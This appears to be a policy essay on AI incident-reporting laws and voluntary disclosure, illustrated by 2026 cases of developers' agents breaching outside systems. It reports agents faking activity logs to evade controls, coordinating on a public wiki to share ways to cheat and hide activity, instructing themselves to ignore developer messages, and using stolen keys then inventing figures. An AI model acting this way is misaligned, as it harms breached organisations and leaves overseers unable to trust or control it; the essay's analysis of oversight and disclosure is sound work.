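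The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much the reporting periods differ. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its agents were responsible, so it knew by then at the latest. If every regime had been in force and the event had qualified under all of them, a report would have been due by 24 July in New York and Illinois, by 26 July under the Code and by 5 August in California.

### What counts as discovery

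Those dates assume that OpenAI discovered a reportable incident when it discovered the intrusion. That is open to argument in California, where the event qualified only if the agents had deceived the company. If OpenAI learned about the faked activity logs only when METR published its investigation on 26 August, it could argue that the 15 days ran until 10 September. The choice of starting date moves the deadline by 36 days, more than the difference between any two of the deadlines.

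SB 53 does not define "discovering". New York's law is more precise, starting its 72-hour clock when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. A court would probably reject a developer's claim that "or" lets it wait for the later of the two, since the reasonable-belief test would then have no effect on a company that kept investigating. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* mentions only the reasonable-belief test for Illinois. The European Code requires a report even if the signatory only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm.

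OpenAI has described a much later starting point in its own practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said on 15 October that the company contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is "confident" it has identified an incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. That point can come weeks after a company first has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

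Suppose monitoring software flags a log on Monday. An engineer reads it on Thursday and suspects that an AI agent altered its records to get past the company's controls, and a team confirms this three weeks later. New York's 72-hour reporting period would probably start on Thursday, if the engineer had enough facts to support the suspicion. A developer in California could argue that it discovered the incident only when the team confirmed it. If a company had promised to act when "confident", that obligation would also begin at confirmation.

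Monday's flag is the hardest part of the example. Nobody had read it, so it is hard to say the company had learned anything, yet a company should not be able to extend its deadline by leaving flags unread. Unread flags will be common. Lehane said OpenAI's review of past incidents covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI picking out material for people to examine. OpenAI also conceded in its technical report on Hugging Face that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Gizmodo took this to be about internal escalation and shutdown, not about telling the public. Even so, a regulator applying a reasonable-belief test would want to know when those signals arrived and who saw them.

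An early start may lead to mistakes in first reports, but California's law lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, so nobody has to finish an investigation before filing. The Code requires a signatory to update its first report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days after that. In California and New York amendments are optional, so a developer could file a thin first report and never add to it.

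### What the report contains

A Californian report has four parts:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

New York's list is the same. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same first three items for Illinois.

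For the Hugging Face intrusion, three of the four items would have taken a few minutes. The second would have been uncomfortable, because the developer has to explain in writing why the event meets the legal definition, which here meant describing how its agents had deceived it. A company's lawyers might well prefer to conclude that the event did not qualify.

The Commission published a template for serious incidents involving general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* notes that the template's fields follow the Code, which lists nine kinds of information. The first report covers seven of them: the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the material showing its involvement, the developer's response, and any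 steps it recommends to the authorities. Later reports add a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. They also add patterns from the developer's monitoring possibly connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The developer must state in the report anything it does not yet know.

The European report is much more useful to anyone who has to act on it. California's form has no separate field for the victim, the model or the developer's response, so the emergency services office learns these things only if the developer includes them in its short statement. The office might have to phone the company before it could warn anyone. However, a developer can complete the shorter form during an emergency. The Code gets much the same benefit by leaving the root cause for later.

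The ninth item also brings some near misses into the European system, but only alongside a serious incident that has already happened. A company with 50 near misses and no serious incident would have no incident report to include them in.

### What becomes public

California's public records exemption for incident reports has no expiry date. The Attorney General or the emergency services office may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

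From 1 January 2027 the emergency services office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first one is due within weeks and may contain very little, since no breakout so far has clearly met the state's definition. The office will struggle to describe only one or two incidents without identifying the company, and if the report covers none, readers will not know whether developers had nothing to report or decided that their incidents did not qualify.

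New York's reports are exempt from the state's public records law too, even after the office passes them to other agencies. The office's yearly summary starts in 2028 and can also recommend changes to the law, which could matter if the office finds that developers are filing almost nothing. Illinois must publish its first annual report on 1 January 2029, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

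The EU has no equivalent of these summaries for general-purpose models. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that reports go to the AI Office and to national authorities. Neither Article 55 nor the Code provides for public summaries of those reports. At most, the Code's signatories promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Those documents describe risks and precautions and need not mention any incident.

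In a case from September, this secrecy kept everyone outside the Commission and OpenAI from working out whether the company had reported an incident promptly. OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant German wiki with their own posts. The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived, according to Fortune. Publishing the date would have revealed nothing about OpenAI's technology or security.

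### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that they have no fixed timetable.

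OpenAI's scheme covers far more events than the law does. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), an incident can come from any stage between development and public use, and it need not have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern. OpenAI released six reports with the announcement. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions to itself in its working summaries to ignore messages from the developer, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched GitHub for exposed access keys, used them without permission to look for a company's earnings, and invented the figures when it could not find them. No American law would have required a report on the second case, in which nobody was hurt and the deception was aimed at a user.

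The weakness of OpenAI's plan is that the most serious cases have no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the track for large investigations, which is meant particularly for complex cases involving third parties. The company says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it does not promise one. The public could therefore learn that a model cheated in a closed test in little more than a week, but wait months to learn of an attack on another company. There are good reasons to take longer when a victim is still fixing security holes, but a short notice that an incident has happened would rarely interfere with that work.

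OpenAI also controls which cases it publishes. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if the safety teams overrule them. This is a useful safeguard, but no outsider takes part. The company warned that its six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. One described an episode from October 2025, about 11 months before publication, although OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the reports within the past six months. It may have noticed that episode long after it happened.

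Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed one, the EU's Code of Practice, but accepted that an abandoned wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of the Code's categories. Chen is right that the industry had no explicit disclosure standards for events that cause no harm, but the Code has set a five-day limit for reporting attacks on outside companies since August 2025, and OpenAI's scheme is looser.

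The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also recently reported similar incidents months after they happened. OpenAI said it would work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria for disclosure.

### What Singapore and Australia asked for

Governments outside the US and the EU have mostly wanted to hear about incidents directly and quickly. On 13 October, Singapore's Coordinating Minister for National Security, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. He was responding to OpenAI's late notice of the breach at Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

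Two days later OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. It did not commit to a number of days, and Lehane said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. OpenAI was also working with the Australian government on recommendations for formal reporting protocols. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that covers technical exchanges on incident response, among other subjects.

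Lehane told reporters that some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to know as soon as the company does. This makes reporting difficult for a company with users in many countries, but a short first notice followed by a fuller report would satisfy both groups.

These notices would go to governments and victims. When OpenAI finds an incident in its review of past activity, it lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named publicly. If the organisation declines, OpenAI publishes a general account. This is fair to a victim that fears embarrassment or further attacks, but citizens may not learn that a public agency holding their data was breached unless the agency tells them.

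### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act was still under revision in early December 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Not all of the industry opposes a federal duty. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and for continued support of state laws until Congress acts. OpenAI was also drafting proposals for how developers should report incidents to the US government.

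A federal rule could change the state systems without repealing them. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's reporting rules. A developer can then choose to comply with the federal standard instead, and if it fails to meet that standard it breaks state law. The federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them from developers that make this choice. New York has a similar provision, but developers there must send the state a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. California should add the same condition before Congress passes a reporting law.

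### Which rules are both mandatory and public

One rule in the table, which requires listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, was not written with AI in mind.

| Regime | Mandatory | Public | Names the developer | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Anonymised yearly summary only, from 2027 | No | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Yes |
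| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Anonymised yearly summary only, from 2028 | No | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Yearly report, from 2029 | Unclear | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Act from 2027; Davis Wright Tremaine dates the reporting duty from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No | No | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | Yes; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
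| US rule for listed companies | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer is the company filing | Four business days after judging the incident material | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework | No | Yes | Yes | 6 or 12 business days; none for large investigations | Since 16 September 2026 |
| Notice sought by Singapore and Australia | Not yet | No | To the government or victim | Immediate, with no number of days agreed | Under discussion in October 2026 |
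| FRONTIER Act | Would be | Under revision | Under revision | Under revision | No |

Every regime designed for AI incidents is either mandatory and confidential or voluntary and public. Only the rule for listed companies is both mandatory and public, and it covers few AI incidents. Disclosure depends on the effect on investors, so a company could leave out an escape that did it no financial damage. A listed company that is breached might also have to disclose the breach without knowing whose agent was responsible.

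A full report may describe a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed, and developers would write less candidly for journalists than for a regulator. These are reasons to keep the contents confidential, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the developer's name, the date it discovered the incident and the date it filed. If an authority published those three facts, outsiders could check whether the developer had met its deadline.

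A developer facing publicity might try harder to convince itself that an event did not qualify, and the present definitions leave plenty of room for that. Publishing the three facts only after the developer had dealt with the incident would reduce this risk but not remove it. The EU could do this fairly easily, since the Code already requires a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

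## Finding the incidents that were never reported

Authorities keep incident reports confidential, so an outsider who suspects a developer of not reporting an incident cannot check the reports. The outsider has to find the incident first and then ask whether it was reported. Incidents came to light in several ways in 2026, only some of which show when the developer learned of the incident.

### Developers searching their own records

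After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched billions of old evaluation and training runs and found the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The Australian government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, failed, and turned to the Medicare portal. It got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States).

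OpenAI learned of this nearly two months later. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, Australian time. OpenAI sent the notice on 10 September to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there first noticed it the following afternoon, during the daily check of the inbox. They treated it as a potential vulnerability and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office was told nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of the breach on 24 September.

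OpenAI was therefore unaware of the breach for about 54 of the 84 days before the notice, and knew about it for the other 30 or so. No Australian law set a deadline for giving notice once OpenAI knew, and the government is still considering a mandatory reporting scheme.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to the email, the agent had found a way to make the government server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI knew about this hole for a month before the server's owner did. Wanting more facts is a weak reason for that delay, because the hole could have been closed without knowing why the agent had gone there.

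Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

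The review was still under way in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) says that it goes back to November 2025. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on it and using about 7,000 specialised processors. By the end of September it had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them, and it expected to find more cases, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *AI agents*. These notices are not a count of breaches, because OpenAI prefers to warn an organisation even when it is unclear whether the information involved was public. The review would also miss any incident from before November 2025, or of a kind that nobody had told the software to look for.

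Anthropic's review shows how much a company's findings depend on what it searches for. The review found three intrusions among about 141,000 evaluation runs, or roughly one in 47,000. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest of the tests to April. Anthropic failed to notice the intrusions for up to three months, then published soon after it looked. But the review did not uncover the false tip that a Claude model had sent to the Philadelphia police 12 days before the announcement. A search for intrusions into production systems would probably miss a message to a police force, even if the run was in the set.

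The same caution applies to reassuring answers. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, appeared before the Australian inquiry, and the company told the inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. That is useful evidence if Anthropic had searched for such incidents, but much weaker if it had searched only for something else.

### Testers and victims

An outside evaluator can also notice an incident before the developer does. OpenAI says that Irregular, a company that tests its models, notified it on 29 July of an incident in a hacking exercise. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access, and the made-up name of one target matched a real domain. Evaluators keep their own records of a test, so they can find such mistakes without the developer's help.

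Victims are less reliable at detecting incidents. Hugging Face detected its own intrusion, but Services Australia did not. Even a victim that sees the damage may not know that an AI agent caused it, or whose agent it was.

### A journalist's question

A question from *The Wall Street Journal* brought the Gemini intrusions to light. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), from the Ukrainian site bzh.life, dates the intrusions to May 2026 but does not say when Google found out.

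The two published figures for Google's delay, about four months and nearly two, can both be right if the longer one starts from the breach and the shorter one from the day Google learned of it. Google would then have learned of the breach in about the second half of July. Anthropic's review and Irregular's notice to OpenAI date from the same weeks, when the Hugging Face attack had given developers and evaluators a reason to check old tests. This estimate is inferred from two rough intervals, and a firm date from Google could overturn it.

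If the inference is right, Google didn't know about the incident for about two months, then knew for about two months without saying so publicly, and no law clearly required it to report.

A reporter can ask a question like this only after getting a lead, often from an employee or a contractor. The press will therefore tend to find incidents that many people at the company knew about and that troubled someone enough to talk.

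### Volunteers on the open web

The German case began on DseWiki, a wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. From late May, OpenAI agents used it as a message board, where they swapped ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup pages. Outside researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and published their findings on 4 September. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, identifies their report as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* and lists Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, among its four authors.

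The Reuters story *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, carried by NDTV, describes how researchers tried to work out whose agents had made more than 15,000 edits at speeds no human could match. About half of the agents had given themselves names suggesting a link with OpenAI, and public server logs linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the hacked website after the episode. OpenAI later confirmed the incident.

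The outsiders who studied the incident had only the text that the agents left on the wiki. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* quotes them as saying that the agents' private reasoning would provide much more evidence about motives. OpenAI has those records, if it kept them. Outsiders can use public text to establish that an incident happened and roughly when, but they can seldom tell what the developer knew.

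On that question, Reuters relied on people familiar with the matter. Two of them said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. That is a fair reason to leave it out of that report, but it does not explain why there was no separate one. The employees' visits support the sources on one point, that somebody at OpenAI knew, and dated logs of those visits could show when.

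The German case cannot yet be classified under a single one of the five situations. OpenAI apparently did not notice the incident from late May until some point in the summer. After that, if Reuters' sources are right, it knew and told nobody outside the company. The European Commission has since received a report but will not give its date. If OpenAI filed before 4 September, the report was confidential, and the accusation of a cover-up is mostly wrong. If it filed afterwards, it may have done so only because the researchers had made the incident public.

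Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding one after another, and within five days of the first report, Fortune (2026) put the number of additional websites at 12. The German wiki had been publicly readable for about three months before the first report. Public traces are easy to miss until somebody publishes an example, and an agent that breaks into a closed system may not leave any public traces.

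| Case | Incident | Developer learned | Public learned | Kind of non-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 or 12 August | 24 September | Unnoticed, then a late notice; no Australian reporting law |
| Three companies (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Unnoticed, then disclosed |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Probably late July | September | Unnoticed, then known, with no clear duty to report |
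| German wiki (OpenAI) | From late May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | 4 September | Unnoticed, then either late or confidential |

Nobody has shown that any of these cases was a clear breach of a reporting duty. In all of them, at least part of the delay came from a failure to notice.

### What METR and Redwood could not examine

An independent investigation with access to a developer's records should do better than any of these routes. OpenAI allowed one after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list what lay outside their remit:

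- the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May;
- the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July;
- whether agents used the same message board to attack targets other than Hugging Face;
- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances;
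- how far the security compromise went, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies worked.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to its package service that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not check the claim about 26 June. These dates make sense for explaining one attack, but they prevented the investigation from finding other incidents. The agent had entered the Medicare portal eight days before the period began. The German wiki also fell outside the investigation, because the agents had been posting there since May and, by OpenAI's account, the activity was unrelated.

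The investigators had generous access within their remit. They read about 1,300 transcripts, received the further data they asked for, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

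Wijk and colleagues also admitted to a conflict of interest that will affect every investigation of this kind. An investigator who is too harsh may discourage developers from inviting anyone in again, and they wrote that this concern had influenced some of their judgments during drafting and redaction. They stood by their findings, and there is no good reason to doubt them on the questions they covered. But a developer that can choose the questions will rarely ask investigators to find out what else happened.

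OpenAI had outside help with part of what METR and Redwood left out. In its running statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers were checking its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network and to third parties. But those advisers were working for OpenAI, and the public depends on the company's account of what they found.

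### Comparing reports with an independent record

These investigations find incidents one at a time, so they cannot show what share of all incidents remains unknown. Medical researchers have measured that share for medical incidents by comparing filed reports with a record that does not depend on anyone choosing to report.

In hospitals, the separate record is the patient's chart. Classen and colleagues reviewed 795 patient records from three American hospitals for *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (2011). Reviewers searched each chart for clues that something had gone wrong, such as an order for an antidote, and a doctor then judged whether the patient had come to harm. This method found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four.

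The inspector general of the US health department did a similar comparison using the charts of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the American insurance scheme for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that staff had reported 14% of harmful events to their own hospital. Staff had not thought of most of the unreported events as something to report. The rest were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

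A companion study the same year, *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, is closer to the AI laws because many states made reporting compulsory. Only an estimated 12% of harmful events met a state's definition of a reportable event, so most harm could legally go unreported. Hospitals reported 1% of all harmful events to the states, which suggests they reported roughly one in twelve of those that qualified. Most of the qualifying events that went unreported had never entered the hospital's internal reporting system, so the inspector general blamed failure to identify events more than concealment of known ones.

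*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each comparing the number of drug side effects reported to a scheme with an estimate of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. In general practice, a median of 80% of serious side effects went unreported, compared with 95% of all side effects. In the hospital studies, serious side effects went unreported about as often as the rest.

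It would be wrong to apply these percentages to AI developers. A doctor may honestly doubt that a drug caused a rash, and thousands of busy staff share the duty to report. A frontier developer has a specialised safety team and automatic logs of what its agents did, which should make reporting easier, but it also has a stronger commercial reason than a nurse to keep quiet. Nobody has done the comparison for AI, so we don't know which effect is larger.

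Independent reviewers could do the equivalent of a chart review by drawing a sample of agent runs from a developer's logs, counting the incidents, and checking how many the developer had reported. But serious incidents are rare. At the rate Anthropic found, a random sample of 1,000 runs would contain on average 0.02 intrusions into someone else's production systems. Reviewers would have to search hundreds of thousands of runs with software, then read a sample of the runs it flagged and, to see what it missed, a sample of those it didn't. The method works only if the logs still exist and nobody has altered them.

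### The Cruise crash

Counting reports would also miss cases where a report exists but leaves out the most important fact. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

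Cruise reported the crash to the road safety regulator, as federal rules required. The report described the collision but left out the dragging. Any tally of reported crashes would still have included this one.

The dragging mattered most to a regulator because it showed a fault in the taxi's software that could have injured somebody else, whereas the human driver had largely caused the first impact. California's motor vehicle department said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. It later commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024, which found that Cruise had meant to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted playback. The review also found that more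 than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October.

The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million. It also admitted submitting a false report, in a settlement with the Justice Department, and paid a further $500,000.

Officials could discover the omission because the taxi's own video was an independent record and two agencies compared what Cruise had told them. An AI authority would need something similar. If a developer reported that its agent had escaped but left out that the agent had falsified its logs, an authority reading a well-written report would have no reason to ask for the logs.

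### Estimating the incidents that nobody has found

When there is no complete independent record, two incomplete ones can still give an estimate of the total. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For incidents, the two catches are the reports an authority holds and the incidents outsiders have found on their own.

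Suppose that an authority holds 20 reports and that outsiders have found 15 incidents, and that 6 incidents are on both lists. Of the 15 that outsiders found, developers had reported 6, or 40%. If outsiders are just as likely to find an unreported incident as a reported one, then developers reported about 40% of all incidents. The 20 reports are 40% of 50, so the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

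The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different incidents, which leaves about 21 that neither the authority nor the outsiders know about.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One more match would lower it to about 43, and one fewer would raise it to 60. A standard correction for small samples gives 47, with a 95% range from about 27 to 67. The bottom of that range is below the 29 incidents already on the lists.

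A larger problem is the assumption that the two lists are independent. A serious incident is more likely to appear on both, because a developer finds it harder to ignore and it leaves more traces for outsiders. The lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. The invented figures below show how large the error can be. Within each row the lists are independent, but serious incidents are more likely to be on each list.

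| | All incidents | Reported | Found by outsiders | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Minor | 60 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 20 | 15 | 6 |

The bottom row has the same 20, 15 and 6 as before, so the formula still gives 50, but the true total is 70. Most of the serious incidents are on at least one list, and most of the minor ones are on neither. Calculating each row separately gives the right answer: 8 × 5 / 4 = 10 serious incidents and 12 × 10 / 2 = 60 minor ones. In practice, an authority would have to guess how to divide the incidents. If it missed a difference between them, its estimate would usually be too low.

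Reports that developers file only after outsiders have found the incident have the same effect. If two of the six matches were of this kind, the authority should leave them off its list, and the calculation becomes 18 × 15 / 4, or about 68. The German wiki may be such a case, so the filing date affects both the estimate and the verdict on OpenAI. Conversely, if outsiders concentrate on incidents they think developers have hidden, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

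No version of the method can count incidents that have no chance of reaching any of the lists. Before OpenAI's review, the Medicare breach was probably one of these incidents, because the agency had not noticed it and there is no sign that it left traces on a public page.

Both lists must also use the same definition of an incident. Outsiders count escapes that harmed nobody, which California's law mostly excludes, so an authority that wants to measure lawbreaking would first have to remove those escapes from the outsiders' list. The Mitiga co-founder counted more than 80 unauthorised agent actions, against about 30 that developers had disclosed, but he does not say how many events are on both lists, so his tally cannot support an estimate. If all 30 are among his 80, the formula gives a total of 80.

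Only the authority can do this calculation for confidential reports, because outsiders cannot see which of the incidents they have found it already knows about. California's emergency services office could compare its files with the published cases each year and include the size of the overlap in its anonymised summary, without naming developers or describing individual reports.

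## How people judge a harmful omission, with and without evidence of the choice

When an unreported incident comes to light, outsiders judge how much to blame whoever kept quiet. Psychologists have studied such judgments for decades, mostly using short stories about individuals. They have repeatedly found that people judge harmful omissions more leniently than equally harmful actions, which they call the omission effect. In some experiments, however, this leniency disappeared when the person left physical evidence of having chosen to do nothing.

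### The tennis player and the witness

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania stories in which someone wants a harm to happen and either acts or keeps quiet. In one story an amateur tennis player, John, is due to play a much stronger opponent, Ivan, in a final with a first prize of $20,000. The night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. He hopes that a stomach ache will keep Ivan awake. In one ending John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it on his own and John says nothing, though he knows Ivan would change his order if warned. Ivan falls ill in both endings.

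In the other story, Ellen sees a car accident and knows that the driver at fault is a man from her town. She does not want the police to punish him, so she either tells them that the other driver caused it or tells them nothing. In both cases, they may fine the wrong man. Of all the stories in these experiments, Ellen's silence is the closest to a missing incident report, because she withholds information that an authority needs.

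The students rated how immoral each character was, from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible in that situation). In the tennis story, 65% rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation, and in the accident story, 68% rated Ellen's silence as less bad than her lie. Only one student, in the tennis story, rated silence as worse. Students who rated the two differently put them about 28 points apart on average. Roughly a third of the students did not consistently rate silence as less bad.

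Spranca and colleagues paid the students by the hour and asked them to write out their reasons, which discouraged hasty answers. The students also read the endings side by side and could see that John wanted the same thing in each. Of the 26 who were lenient towards John's silence and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that he had played a smaller part in the outcome and that this was a good reason for judging him differently. One wrote that John "doesn't plant the seed" but only lets it grow. Other students thought that Ellen should have spoken up but had a right to mind her own business.

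To test whether people judge John's silence less harshly because they think he wants the harm less, the researchers gave 36 people a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Thirty-three agreed that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or stayed silent. Ten of those 33 still judged his silence less immoral, and none judged it worse. In a similar version of Ellen's story, the figure was 5 out of 33, which could be due to chance.

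The omission effect therefore survived when intentions were plainly equal, but the share of people who showed it fell from about two thirds to less than a third. The researchers had also changed other details, such as leaving out what happened to Ivan, so the drop cannot be attributed to intention alone. One participant anticipated later research by writing that John was equally immoral in both endings, but that when he stayed silent "only John will ever know the immorality of his deeds".

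Spranca and colleagues called the effect a bias. They accepted that actions and omissions usually differ in ways that matter, since a person who does nothing may not have known about the danger, and acting takes effort, which is a sign of stronger intention. They thought people learn a sensible rule of thumb, to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, and keep applying it when those differences are absent.

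A later brain-scanning study fits that account. People who judged harmful acts and harmful omissions to be equally bad showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate thought, than people who judged the acts to be worse (Brown University, 2011). The psychologist Fiery Cushman had expected the opposite. Leniency towards omissions may therefore be the quick response, while treating the two alike may take effort. That does not make the effortful judgment right, and brain activity is only an indirect sign of how carefully somebody is reasoning.

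### Does the effect hold up?

Critics suspected that the omission effect depended on asking people to compare the two endings directly. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans recruited online, and published their plan before collecting data. Each participant saw only one ending of each story and had to answer five comprehension questions correctly before giving ratings.

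The table gives the difference between action and silence on each measure as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. In every row, people rated the character who acted higher.

| What participants rated | Tennis player | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| How immoral the behaviour was | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| How much compensation the victim should get | 0.53 | 0.40 |
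| Whether the character understood the effect on the victim | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Whether the character intended it | 0.28 | 0.58 |

A d of 0.45 is a moderate effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the recommendation would judge John more harshly than a random person who read about his silence about 62% of the time. The two groups differ on average, but their ratings overlap considerably.

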